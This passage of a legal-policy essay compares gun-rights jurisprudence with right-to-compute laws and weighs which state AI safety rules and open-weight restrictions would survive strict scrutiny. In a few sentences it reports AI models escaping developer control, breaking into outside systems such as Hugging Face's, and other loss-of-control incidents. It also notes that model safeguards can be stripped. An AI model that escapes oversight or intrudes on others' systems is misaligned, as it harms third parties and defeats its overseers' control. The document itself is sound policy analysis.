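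*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) replaced this balancing with a test based on history. If a law restricts people from keeping or carrying weapons, the judge presumes that it is unconstitutional, and the government must show that it fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Proof that the law saves lives isn't enough to uphold it. The government usually cites old laws as evidence, and the judge considers how many places had them, whether people accepted them, and whether they restricted guns in a similar way and for a similar reason.

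Winkler objects that legislators in 1800 may not have passed a particular gun law because nobody had thought of it or could enforce it. Background checks on every buyer, for example, would have been impossible. Lund replies that a right means little if the government can restrict it for any reasonable purpose, and points to free speech, where courts require the government to show a real need and a tailored rule. This argument is a good reason to reject rational basis review, but it supports something like strict scrutiny at least as well as it supports a test that looks for similar old laws.

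Lower courts used *Bruen* to strike down several established rules, including a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling against that ban by eight votes to one. No early American law had disarmed domestic abusers, but some had made dangerous people post a bond, and others had punished people for terrifying the public with weapons. The Court drew from both the general principle that the government may disarm someone who poses a clear physical threat to another person. Justice Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, dissented because neither kind of law had taken anyone's guns away.

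The Court ruled for gun owners twice in June 2026. In *United States v. Hemani*, it unanimously held that the government could not prosecute a man for owning a pistol merely because he used marijuana about every other day, according to McGuireWoods' *SCOTUS Firearms Developments Set to Reshape Regulatory Landscape*. The ruling covers only his circumstances. The justices did not decide whether the government may disarm drug users it can prove are dangerous, and they left alone the federal ban on gun possession by felons (NC Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

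A week later, in *Wolford*, the Court voted six to three to strike down a Hawaii law that barred people with carry permits from taking guns into shops and restaurants unless the owner expressly agreed. Hawaii cited its long history of restricting weapons, but the Court answered that "merely local attitudes" can't change the meaning of a constitutional right. Business owners in Hawaii can still refuse entry to people with guns.

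The next major ruling will be about which weapons the Second Amendment protects. On December 2, the justices heard challenges to bans on AR-15 rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. In *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans*, Ford (2026) reports that the justices seemed sceptical of the bans, but that Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett also seemed unwilling to accept the challengers' arguments. The Court will probably decide by June 2027.

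*Heller* suggested that the right covers weapons in common use for lawful purposes. White, in *From Muskets to Machine Guns?*, calls this circular, because the government can ban a new weapon before it becomes common and then defend the ban by pointing out that few people own one. Manufacturers, meanwhile, have an incentive to sell as many as possible before legislators act.

Many restrictions have survived. Licensed dealers still have to run background checks, states can still require training for a carry permit, and new machine guns remain illegal for civilians. Even strict scrutiny has blocked fewer restrictions than its supporters hoped. At the NRA's urging, a handful of states have added that standard to the gun rights in their constitutions. Missouri is one, but its supreme court still upheld a ban on gun possession by people with nonviolent felony convictions.

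Ordinary law also restricts guns without mentioning them. Blocher and Miller (2016) point out in *What Is Gun Control?* that *Heller* struck down a rule requiring owners to keep guns locked or disassembled, but that a court could impose much the same duty through negligence law. The Montana Supreme Court did something close to this in 1996, when it held that gun owners owe the public a duty to store their guns safely. A Montana court could face a similar question if a developer argued that a negligence verdict restricted its right to compute.

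### Which instruments have AI counterparts

Right-to-compute laws and bills copy only some of what the gun-rights movement built.

| Gun-rights instrument | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| State preemption of local rules | Montana's Act, Ohio's bill and several other state bills |
| Penalties for local officials | None in the right-to-compute bills; Virginia's failed bill would have let people sue governments for damages |
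| Carrying without a permit | Montana's strict test for any permit that restricts computing |
| Ban on a federal registry | None in the bills |
| Limits on research funding | None in the bills |
| Immunity for manufacturers | No general immunity; a narrower US Senate proposal in 2025 |
| Laws overriding private owners' rules | None in the bills; Montana's Act binds only governments |
| Strict scrutiny in state constitutions | Strict scrutiny by statute in Montana |

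Preemption is the closest match between the gun laws and Montana's Right to Compute Act, though the Act leaves local governments more room to regulate. Montana exempts shooting ranges from state and local noise standards, while the Act lists data centre noise among the reasons that can justify a restriction.

The comparison with carry permits is looser. Gun owners wanted to remove existing licensing systems, some more than a century old. No American needs a general licence to use AI, so computing campaigners are mostly trying to prevent rules that legislators might pass later. That may be easier than removing existing rules, but it may be harder to interest voters in a restriction that nobody has felt yet.

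Identity checks on large cloud customers would create the kind of record that the 1986 Act's ban on a federal registry forbids for guns. If Congress barred officials from collecting such records, they would have trouble finding out who was training very large models, even if a law on training remained in force.

Strict scrutiny would require the government to prove that a rule is necessary, and a Dickey Amendment for AI would make that proof harder to get. AI companies and private donors fund a lot of safety research, so losing federal money might do less damage than it did to gun research. But the government would then depend heavily on evidence from the companies it wanted to regulate.

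Immunity would also undercut Barkley and Chinault's argument for punishing harmful conduct instead of restricting tools. If Congress left tools unrestricted and also protected developers from lawsuits, victims could pursue only the person who misused a model, who might be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The Reason Foundation's objection to punishing AI companies for other people's misuse follows the same reasoning as the 2005 gun law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 proposal was narrower than that law. It would have protected developers from some suits over errors when professionals such as doctors used their tools, if the developers published information about how their models worked.

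The constitutional text is a more serious problem for the analogy. Gun owners could quote an amendment that mentions arms, and they held to their reading of it for decades while most judges disagreed. Computing campaigners have to derive their right from property, speech or privacy. The source of the right also affects the test a court would use. Montana's Act lets a government defend a rule with evidence of danger, but under *Bruen*'s method, officials would have to look for an eighteenth- or nineteenth-century law that resembled a limit on AI. Treating AI as a kind of weapon under the Second Amendment, as Open Source Defense proposes, could therefore make safety rules much harder to defend.

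The campaign also has no mass membership, and no organisation like the NRA to warn legislators that thousands of local voters will remember their votes on compute. About a third of American adults own a gun. Many people use AI, but few seem to regard it as part of their identity, and the voters who feel most strongly about data centres oppose them, as Ohio's 21 local ballot results showed.

Gun laws usually affect something voters keep at home, whereas a limit on frontier training affects a few companies. If courts protected computing in common use, laptops and ordinary chatbots would easily qualify, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would not.

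Users might still organise if a government took away a model they relied on. Morton Grove's ban covered only one village, but it helped change the law in nearly every state. The withdrawal of Fable 5 affected far more people but lasted less than a month.

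## Which AI safety rules a right of access would put at risk

The frontier safety laws that states have passed so far, in California, New York and Illinois, make the largest developers publish safety plans and report accidents. They don't take models away from anyone, and users would hardly notice them. Other proposals are much stricter and go as far as limiting how much computing power a company may use for AI research. According to one prediction in press coverage of the right-to-compute bills, most AI oversight could not meet Montana's standard.

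No state has both a right to compute and a frontier safety law, so the predicted conflict between them is untested. Michigan could be the first to face it. Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator there, introduced a frontier safety bill in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Mackinac Center has urged the state to copy Montana's right-to-compute law.

Suppose a state has a law like Montana's Act and its courts adopt the broad reading, under which any restriction on computing needs a compelling reason. An AI developer challenging safety rules in court would then have the best chance against those made by agencies and cities, since a legislature can override its own Act.

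### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) reports. Developers also publish a report with each new frontier model.

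New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now use nearly the same definitions. The main differences are in timing and checking:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
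| Private lawsuits over violations | Only by whistleblowers | Barred | Barred |

SB 53 lets companies decide what level of safety is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it has already released would have no duty under the law to reduce it.

A developer would struggle to show that such a law restricts computing at all, because it can still buy any chip and train any model. The developer's best argument is that the law makes publishing the report a condition of release. Illinois requires the report before a developer deploys a new model, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, so a company that hasn't published it cannot lawfully release the model. Montana's Act counts a "condition" as a government action.

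Even if a judge accepted this argument, the state should win. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, and it is hard to think of a milder rule than requiring a company to describe its own precautions. Many companies already publish a technical summary (a system card) when they release a model. A developer would have a stronger case arguing that the duty is compelled speech.

The compute threshold is the weakest part of the state's case. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that the threshold has no strong technical basis and that equally capable models can face different rules. The European Union's AI Act handles this better. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most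 advanced ones. A company with a large but less capable model could cite the European rule as proof that a less restrictive option is available. A state could meet this objection by adding a similar exception.

### Incident reports

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents. In California these include major cyberattacks, threats from biological or chemical weapons that a model made possible, and loss of control over a model, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these reports from public records requests, so a company doesn't have to reveal its weaknesses to attackers.

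A duty to report AI incidents to the state requires some staff time from a company after something has gone wrong. It doesn't delay a release or limit what anyone may run, so a court probably wouldn't apply strict scrutiny. If it did, the state could argue that it can't warn a hospital about an escaped AI agent unless someone reports the escape.

Recent events make that argument easier. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor tests of its models that summer. Bonta says experimental versions got out of the company's control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. The suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose the episode promptly. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill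 Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

Incident reports also matter for every stricter rule, because they supply the evidence required under Montana's standard. Campaigners who want the government to prove that AI is dangerous have little reason to oppose a reporting law, since the reports would help show whether it is.

### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must be independent and experienced, see all the necessary material and respect the developer's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The audit confirms whether the company has followed its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), but it does not certify that a model is safe.

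California and New York both considered audits and dropped them, which would help a developer argue that disclosure alone is a workable and milder alternative. Illinois could answer that disclosure without checking serves a different purpose, because a company can publish a good plan and ignore it. Americans for Responsible Innovation has complained that SB 53 lacks any way to verify that companies keep their commitments.

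The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that nobody yet has the infrastructure to do these audits credibly. If that is still true in 2028, a developer could argue that the state is imposing a cost without protecting anyone. But auditors have had little reason to build that infrastructure before a law required it, and Illinois gave them about 18 months.

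The audit also restricts very little, because a developer that fails it can keep training and selling models. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is at most 0.6 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

California may soon go further with the Assure Act, a December 2026 bill that would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). If these resident auditors could delay a training run, they would restrict computing in a way that a yearly visit does not.

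### Large companies and private individuals

The large-developer duties don't apply to a student, a hobbyist or a family with a home server, because they cover only developers with half a billion dollars in revenue and an enormous training run. This is a strong reason to doubt that such laws threaten individual access to AI. Users might get a new model a little later or pay a little more for it, but the state doesn't take any AI away from them.

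Some advocates of the right object to the laws anyway. The R Street Institute put the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies. Barkley and Chinault say that paperwork can infringe the right to compute, and cite Colorado's AI Act because small businesses had to comply with it. That reasoning doesn't apply well to the frontier laws. Colorado regulated ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about people, while the frontier laws mainly burden a few of the richest technology companies in the world.

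Not all free-market organisations oppose these laws. AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### Who can reach 10^26 operations

Barkley and Chinault still worry that a threshold meant for the largest developers will one day apply to everyone else. For now, a threshold of 10^26 operations is far beyond what someone with a single chip could reach. A powerful AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it averages 40 per cent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to reach the threshold.

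A company that wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 32,000 such chips, which would cost about $140 million to rent at $2 an hour each. Barkley and Chinault warn that licensing tied to compute thresholds could make it illegal for universities and independent researchers to train advanced models without approval. At this threshold, few of them could afford a training run large enough to need approval.

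The number of models above the line will still grow. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration chose it in 2023. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Those models will mostly come from companies spending more on training, so this growth doesn't make the law any more likely to apply to a home user.

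Better training methods are a more serious problem. The 2024 Epoch AI paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, twelve halvings in eight years would cut the requirement by a factor of about 4,000. By late 2034, someone could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with about 2.4 × 10^22. One of today's chips could do that in just under two years, and eight chips in three months.

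This projection is very uncertain. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. At the slow end, a single chip in 2034 would still need almost 70 years, and at the fast end it would need about five days. The estimate also rests on models from 2012 to 2023, and progress may be faster now. But some techniques help huge training runs much more than small ones, so a hobbyist might gain less than a laboratory.

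A law with a 10^26 threshold would not cover the hobbyist of 2034, even though the hobbyist's model would be as capable as the ones the law was written for. Developers can get around the threshold sooner by distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. If legislators later wanted to cover such models again, they might have to lower the threshold until it reached people with a few chips at home. So the campaigners' fear of a falling threshold has some technical basis.

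If legislators care mainly about new and unfamiliar abilities, they could instead keep the threshold high and leave older capabilities alone, since by then people will know much more about how dangerous those are. But if one of those older capabilities is designing a pathogen, it will still be just as dangerous, and cheap training will have made it available to many more people.

The revenue threshold protects individuals more reliably than the compute threshold, because better training methods don't affect it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed relying more on this approach by regulating the large businesses that build the most powerful models, rather than models with particular technical features. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model would escape regulation.

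California has also made it harder for officials to lower the threshold in SB 53. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The state must reassess the law's definitions every year, but changing the threshold would require new legislation.

### Identity checks on large cloud customers

None of the three state laws makes cloud companies check who is renting their chips. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done so. It required operators of large computing clusters to have written procedures for any customer renting enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, including a way to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

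Montana's standard would probably apply to a rule that requires cloud customers to give their names, because the rule puts a condition on lawful use of the computers. A customer who sued would first have to persuade the judge that the Act protects people who rent computers through the cloud, but the cloud company could also sue as the owner of the machines.

The outcome would depend on how much computing triggered the check. If the rule applied only to someone renting tens of thousands of chips for months, the state could argue that it affected only a handful of customers, who would already have signed contracts and passed credit checks. The obvious alternative, restricting chip sales, would burden far more people. A rule that covered a student renting one chip for a weekend would be much harder to defend.

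The government would face pressure to widen a check on large training runs, because a customer could avoid it by dividing a run among several providers and staying below the limit at each. Lowering the limit would catch more of these customers, but also many more innocent ones. It would be better for providers to report large orders to one office that could add them up, though this would give the government a fuller record of who is computing what.

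### Testing and shutdown requirements

A government can require a developer to test a model and publish the results, or it can forbid the model's release unless it passes. SB 53 is close to the first, milder approach. New York's legislature took the stricter approach in 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, but the amended law relies on disclosure.

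A pass-or-fail test would clearly restrict computing. Montana's Act explicitly mentions tests, and a developer that failed could not release its model. The rule would also directly affect ordinary users, who would have to wait for the model or do without it.

The state's chances in court would depend on what kind of test it required. It would have a stronger case if officials had 30 days to check whether a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the developer could release the model if they found nothing, because the danger is specific and the delay is short. The developer would argue that it already runs such tests voluntarily. The state could reply that a company may cut its testing short when a competitor is about to release something better, and that nobody can undo the damage once people have used the model to make the virus. A vague requirement that a model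 be "safe" would probably fail, because neither the developer nor the judge could tell how restrictive it was.

A duty to be able to switch a model off is easier to defend, since the developer can run the model normally until it has to be shut down. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules after a series of incidents with rogue AI, and revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed. Barkley and Chinault accept human override mechanisms for AI that controls critical infrastructure. They don't extend this to models in general, but the case for an off switch in a power plant's software seems to apply also to a model capable of attacking the plant.

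A right-to-compute law could have the most practical effect on AI safety where a governor acts through state agencies, as Newsom did. If Ohio passed its bill and its governor gave the same order, the agencies would have to show that each rule restricting computing was narrowly tailored. The legislature could still impose the same rules itself, because the bill exempts it.

### Licences

Barkley and Chinault treat licensing as the clearest kind of infringement, and Montana's Act expressly covers permits. A developer who challenged a licensing rule could therefore easily get a court to apply strict scrutiny.

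The state would then have to explain why published frameworks, incident reports, audits and tests would not be enough. Its one good answer is that all of these leave the final decision to the company. If an audit shows that a developer has ignored its own safety plan, Illinois can fine it, but the dangerous training run may be over by then. A licensing requirement lets the government block the run before it starts.

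That answer works best for a narrow licence. A state might require a licence only for training runs above 10^26 operations, exempt models built for tasks such as weather forecasting, set a deadline for decisions and make officials explain refusals. A judge who had seen evidence of escaped models might accept such a licence. But the state would still have to show that training itself is dangerous, and that it could not wait and regulate the finished model.

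A requirement that anyone who uses "advanced AI" in a product hold a general licence would almost certainly fail under a right of access. It would cover a start-up that adds a chatbot to a booking website, and the government could not plausibly claim that public safety depends on approving that chatbot first. The campaigners' argument against this kind of rule is persuasive even without a new right.

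### California's limits on self-improving AI

The most restrictive state proposal so far is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which California State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, the first day of the legislative session. Attorney General Bonta is a sponsor. The announcement from Becker's office, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated December 4.

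The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Focal News describes these main terms:

- Leading developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power between safety work and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- The state would cap the share of its computing power that a company could devote to recursive self-improvement.
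- A company would have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models.
- The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them.

Published accounts differ on when the limits would apply. The first Focal News report presented the cap and waiting period as ordinary duties. The next day, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described them as powers the emergency office could use only after certain findings, when AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then also require companies to devote a set percentage of their computing power to reducing risk.

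In court, a limit that applied only after officials found a specific danger would look much more narrowly tailored than a permanent one, because the state would have to produce its evidence before restricting anyone.

California law doesn't recognize a right to compute, but under Montana's standard the cap would clearly be a restriction, because it would limit companies' use of their own chips for training models, which is what the chips are for. The state could cite a serious interest, since AI companies themselves, including Anthropic, have warned that self-improvement could lead to humans losing control. It could also point out that the bill covers only five companies and lets them use the rest of their computing power as they like.

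Capping the share of chips is an odd way to limit this danger, however. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement, while one with 100,000 chips could use only 20,000. A company could also raise its own limit by buying more chips. A developer's lawyers would argue that the rule reflects a company's size more than the risk. A fixed limit would be easier to justify, though it would restrict the biggest companies most.

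The state would also have to define self-improvement. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a laboratory that lets thousands of agents design the next model by themselves. A rule that covered both would restrict a lot of harmless work.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a separate bill that would temporarily halt the development of self-improving AI. A complete halt is harder than a cap to defend as narrow. An end date would make it easier to defend, as it would for a data-centre moratorium, particularly if the state used the time to work out permanent rules.

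Neither bill would stop an individual from owning a computer or using an existing model. Both could delay better models, which might bring better medicine as well as better tools for hackers. Slower progress would be a real loss, but a right to use what one owns doesn't obviously include a right to have companies invent things quickly.

### How much oversight would fail

The main duties in all three frontier safety laws leave developers free to train and release what they like. Most of those duties would therefore probably survive a challenge under Montana's standard, or never have to meet its strict test. The prediction that most oversight could not meet that standard is too broad because it rests on the assumption that every duty is a restriction.

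The prediction is more convincing for rules that states have not yet passed, especially open-ended licences and general pauses. Governments lost most of the federal strict scrutiny cases that Adam Winkler counted. No court has weighed a risk quite like this one, but a state should expect difficulty defending such a rule even with good evidence.

Under a right of access, rules that let a government act on a danger are more likely to fail than rules that only require its disclosure. Disclosure could still lead to stricter rules if incident reports give the state the proof it needs to justify them, but those rules would arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe only if smaller accidents happen first.

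### Federal rules

A state right to compute does not change federal rules, including export controls on chips. A Montana company that wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China would need the same federal export licence as a company in California, and could not use the Right to Compute Act as a defence. Only Congress, a federal agency or a court applying federal law could relax the requirement.

Members of Congress have proposed federal versions of many of the rules discussed above. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett,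 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Either bill would apply in Montana too if Congress passed it.

OpenAI has suggested that Congress write the three state safety laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under that plan, a developer with a data centre in Montana would have to make the same disclosures as one in Illinois, and Montana's right to compute would not exempt it.

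A state could refuse to help enforce a federal limit on computing. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers, and the same principle would let Montana keep its officials from enforcing such a limit. But the federal government would need less help than it did with gun buyers, who are spread across thousands of towns, because the largest training runs take place in a small number of data centres that federal inspectors could visit themselves.

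## The dispute over restricting open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for both sides because inspectors could never visit every computer that holds a copy. Downloading a model and running it at home is exactly what campaigners want to protect with a right to compute. But nobody can recall a model once it is published, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

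A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Criminals have no reason to switch. A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication, when the model hasn't yet hurt anyone and the evidence of danger is weakest.

### Kimi K3 and the open letter

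On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of web interface coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as Stout (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

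OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell closed models, warned policymakers about powerful open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that extra scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

On July 24, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026) wrote in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2.

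The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. They also want to avoid depending on a few closed models, any of which could fail or be hacked. In the letter, they appeal to competition, customers' control over their own systems and American leadership (though they never mention China), but they don't claim an individual right.

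The argument about outside researchers relies on the same comparison with open-source software that Zuckerberg makes. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, show why the comparison is imperfect. Developers of open-weight models often keep their training data secret, so outsiders can find a fault without being able to trace its cause or correct it at the source. More inspection also does little to stop deliberate misuse.

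Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't sign. In a statement on July 27, he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

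Amodei's main disagreement with the letter is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories discuss cybersecurity but not biology, so they don't answer his example. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects to his separate concern about China, arguing that worrying about capability in the wrong state's hands "is not a safety argument" and noting that Anthropic sells models to the US government.

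### Dean Ball's economic objection

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, had criticised open weights a week before the letter. The X user onusoz (2026) copied his post in full while complaining about "crony capitalist cartels". Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI. He thought a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He did not think K3 made the world noticeably more dangerous, but he expected later models to.

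Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts much of the economic argument in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Free models reduce what closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less to spend on the next model. But he welcomes this, because slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to solve the problems new capabilities bring, and because power would be less concentrated. On that view, Ball's objection supports open weights on safety grounds.

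Stout rejects Ball's conclusion, noting that Linux, the free operating system, copied many functions of Windows, yet companies built large businesses on Linux and no government had to take over. Stout adds that Ball can't plausibly claim both that frontier models remain far more valuable than free ones and that free models will eliminate investment in frontier models.

Linux is an imperfect precedent, because training a frontier model costs a huge amount before anyone knows whether the model will sell. Moonshot's experience offers some support for Stout. Scientific American reported that demand for K3 was so high that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. But Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so it faced no competition from other companies hosting the same model.

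### How far open models trail closed ones

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the gap at well under a year:

- In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute put the general gap at four to eight months in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models, many of them open, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, as Mahmood (2026) told a House committee.
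- In May, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), placed the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.
- In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reported that the July gap was larger when a model had to carry out a complete hacking operation. Kimi K3 also looked weaker in security tests than in coding. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. But The Decoder reported that K3 helped with offensive tasks without refusing. Lambert estimated the overall gap at three to five months, and Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six in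 *On Kimi K3*.

A six-month gap between closed and open models gives defenders some warning, because tests of closed models show what open ones will probably be able to do next. But six months isn't long for a hospital or water company that has to replace old equipment.

### Would only outlaws have AI?

Opponents of a ban argue that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", a slogan the blogger Scott Alexander examines in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic made a similar argument in June when it protested the order that took Fable 5 away from users. It said other companies' models had the same capability, so a restriction takes capability only from "the people who follow the rules", as The Next Web puts it.

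Taken literally, the slogan is wrong about open weights, because everyone could still use closed models under a ban. A more careful version is that criminals would keep open models while law-abiding people lost a tool they need for defence. That is true only if criminals can evade the ban, foreign developers keep publishing good models, and closed models are a poor substitute for open ones in defence.

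Criminals could copy the files, but running the largest models is harder. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Most people would have to rent that hardware, and a government could order cloud companies to refuse them.

A ban on the largest open-weight models would stop many amateurs but few foreign intelligence services or well-funded criminal gangs. It could be worthwhile if the main danger is a lone novice trying to make a pathogen, but it would do little against professional hackers. Smaller models would be much harder to control, and they keep improving.

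Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. An American law can't stop them, but the Chinese government could, and Ball was surprised that it allows the release of models as good as K3. If China stopped allowing open releases, an American ban would keep the newest open models from nearly everyone, including criminals, though older models would stay in circulation.

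Hugging Face's use of open models against an attack suggests that there is a good case for using them defensively in cybersecurity. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas cheap local models could check them for phishing and suspicious activity. Closed models may also refuse legitimate security work because it looks like an attack, and a government can withdraw them, as happened with Fable 5.

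David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares this reasoning to the slogan that a good guy with a gun stops a bad one. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he calls that an ideological principle rather than a policy based on evidence, and says that even if defenders eventually caught up, the world might first suffer a period of "carnage". He also notes that Zuckerberg makes an exception for biological threats, where the slogan is least persuasive.

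### The House chairmen's report

In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, proposed restrictions based on where a model comes from. In a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee, they compared Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

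The chairmen examined three American companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and said it might need six months to replace one model. Anysphere built its flagship coding model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

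Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. Contractors could seek only narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

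These limits wouldn't stop a family from downloading a Chinese model. The government is free to choose its suppliers, so a condition in a federal contract is easier to defend than a ban on possession. The infrastructure rule goes further, because it would restrict how private utilities use their own computers even if they sell nothing to the government.

The chairmen also warn that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to the earlier estimates, so the gap has barely changed, but a model that far behind is now capable enough to be dangerous.

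Security concerns divide people who otherwise favour access to AI. Thierer supported Ohio's right-to-compute bill partly by warning that regulation could make America lose its race with China. The chairmen share that fear but conclude that the government should restrict some models, though they also call for an American open-weight programme. Semafor reports that Senator Tom Cotton, another Republican, likewise wants to ban agencies and contractors from using Chinese models while encouraging open American ones.

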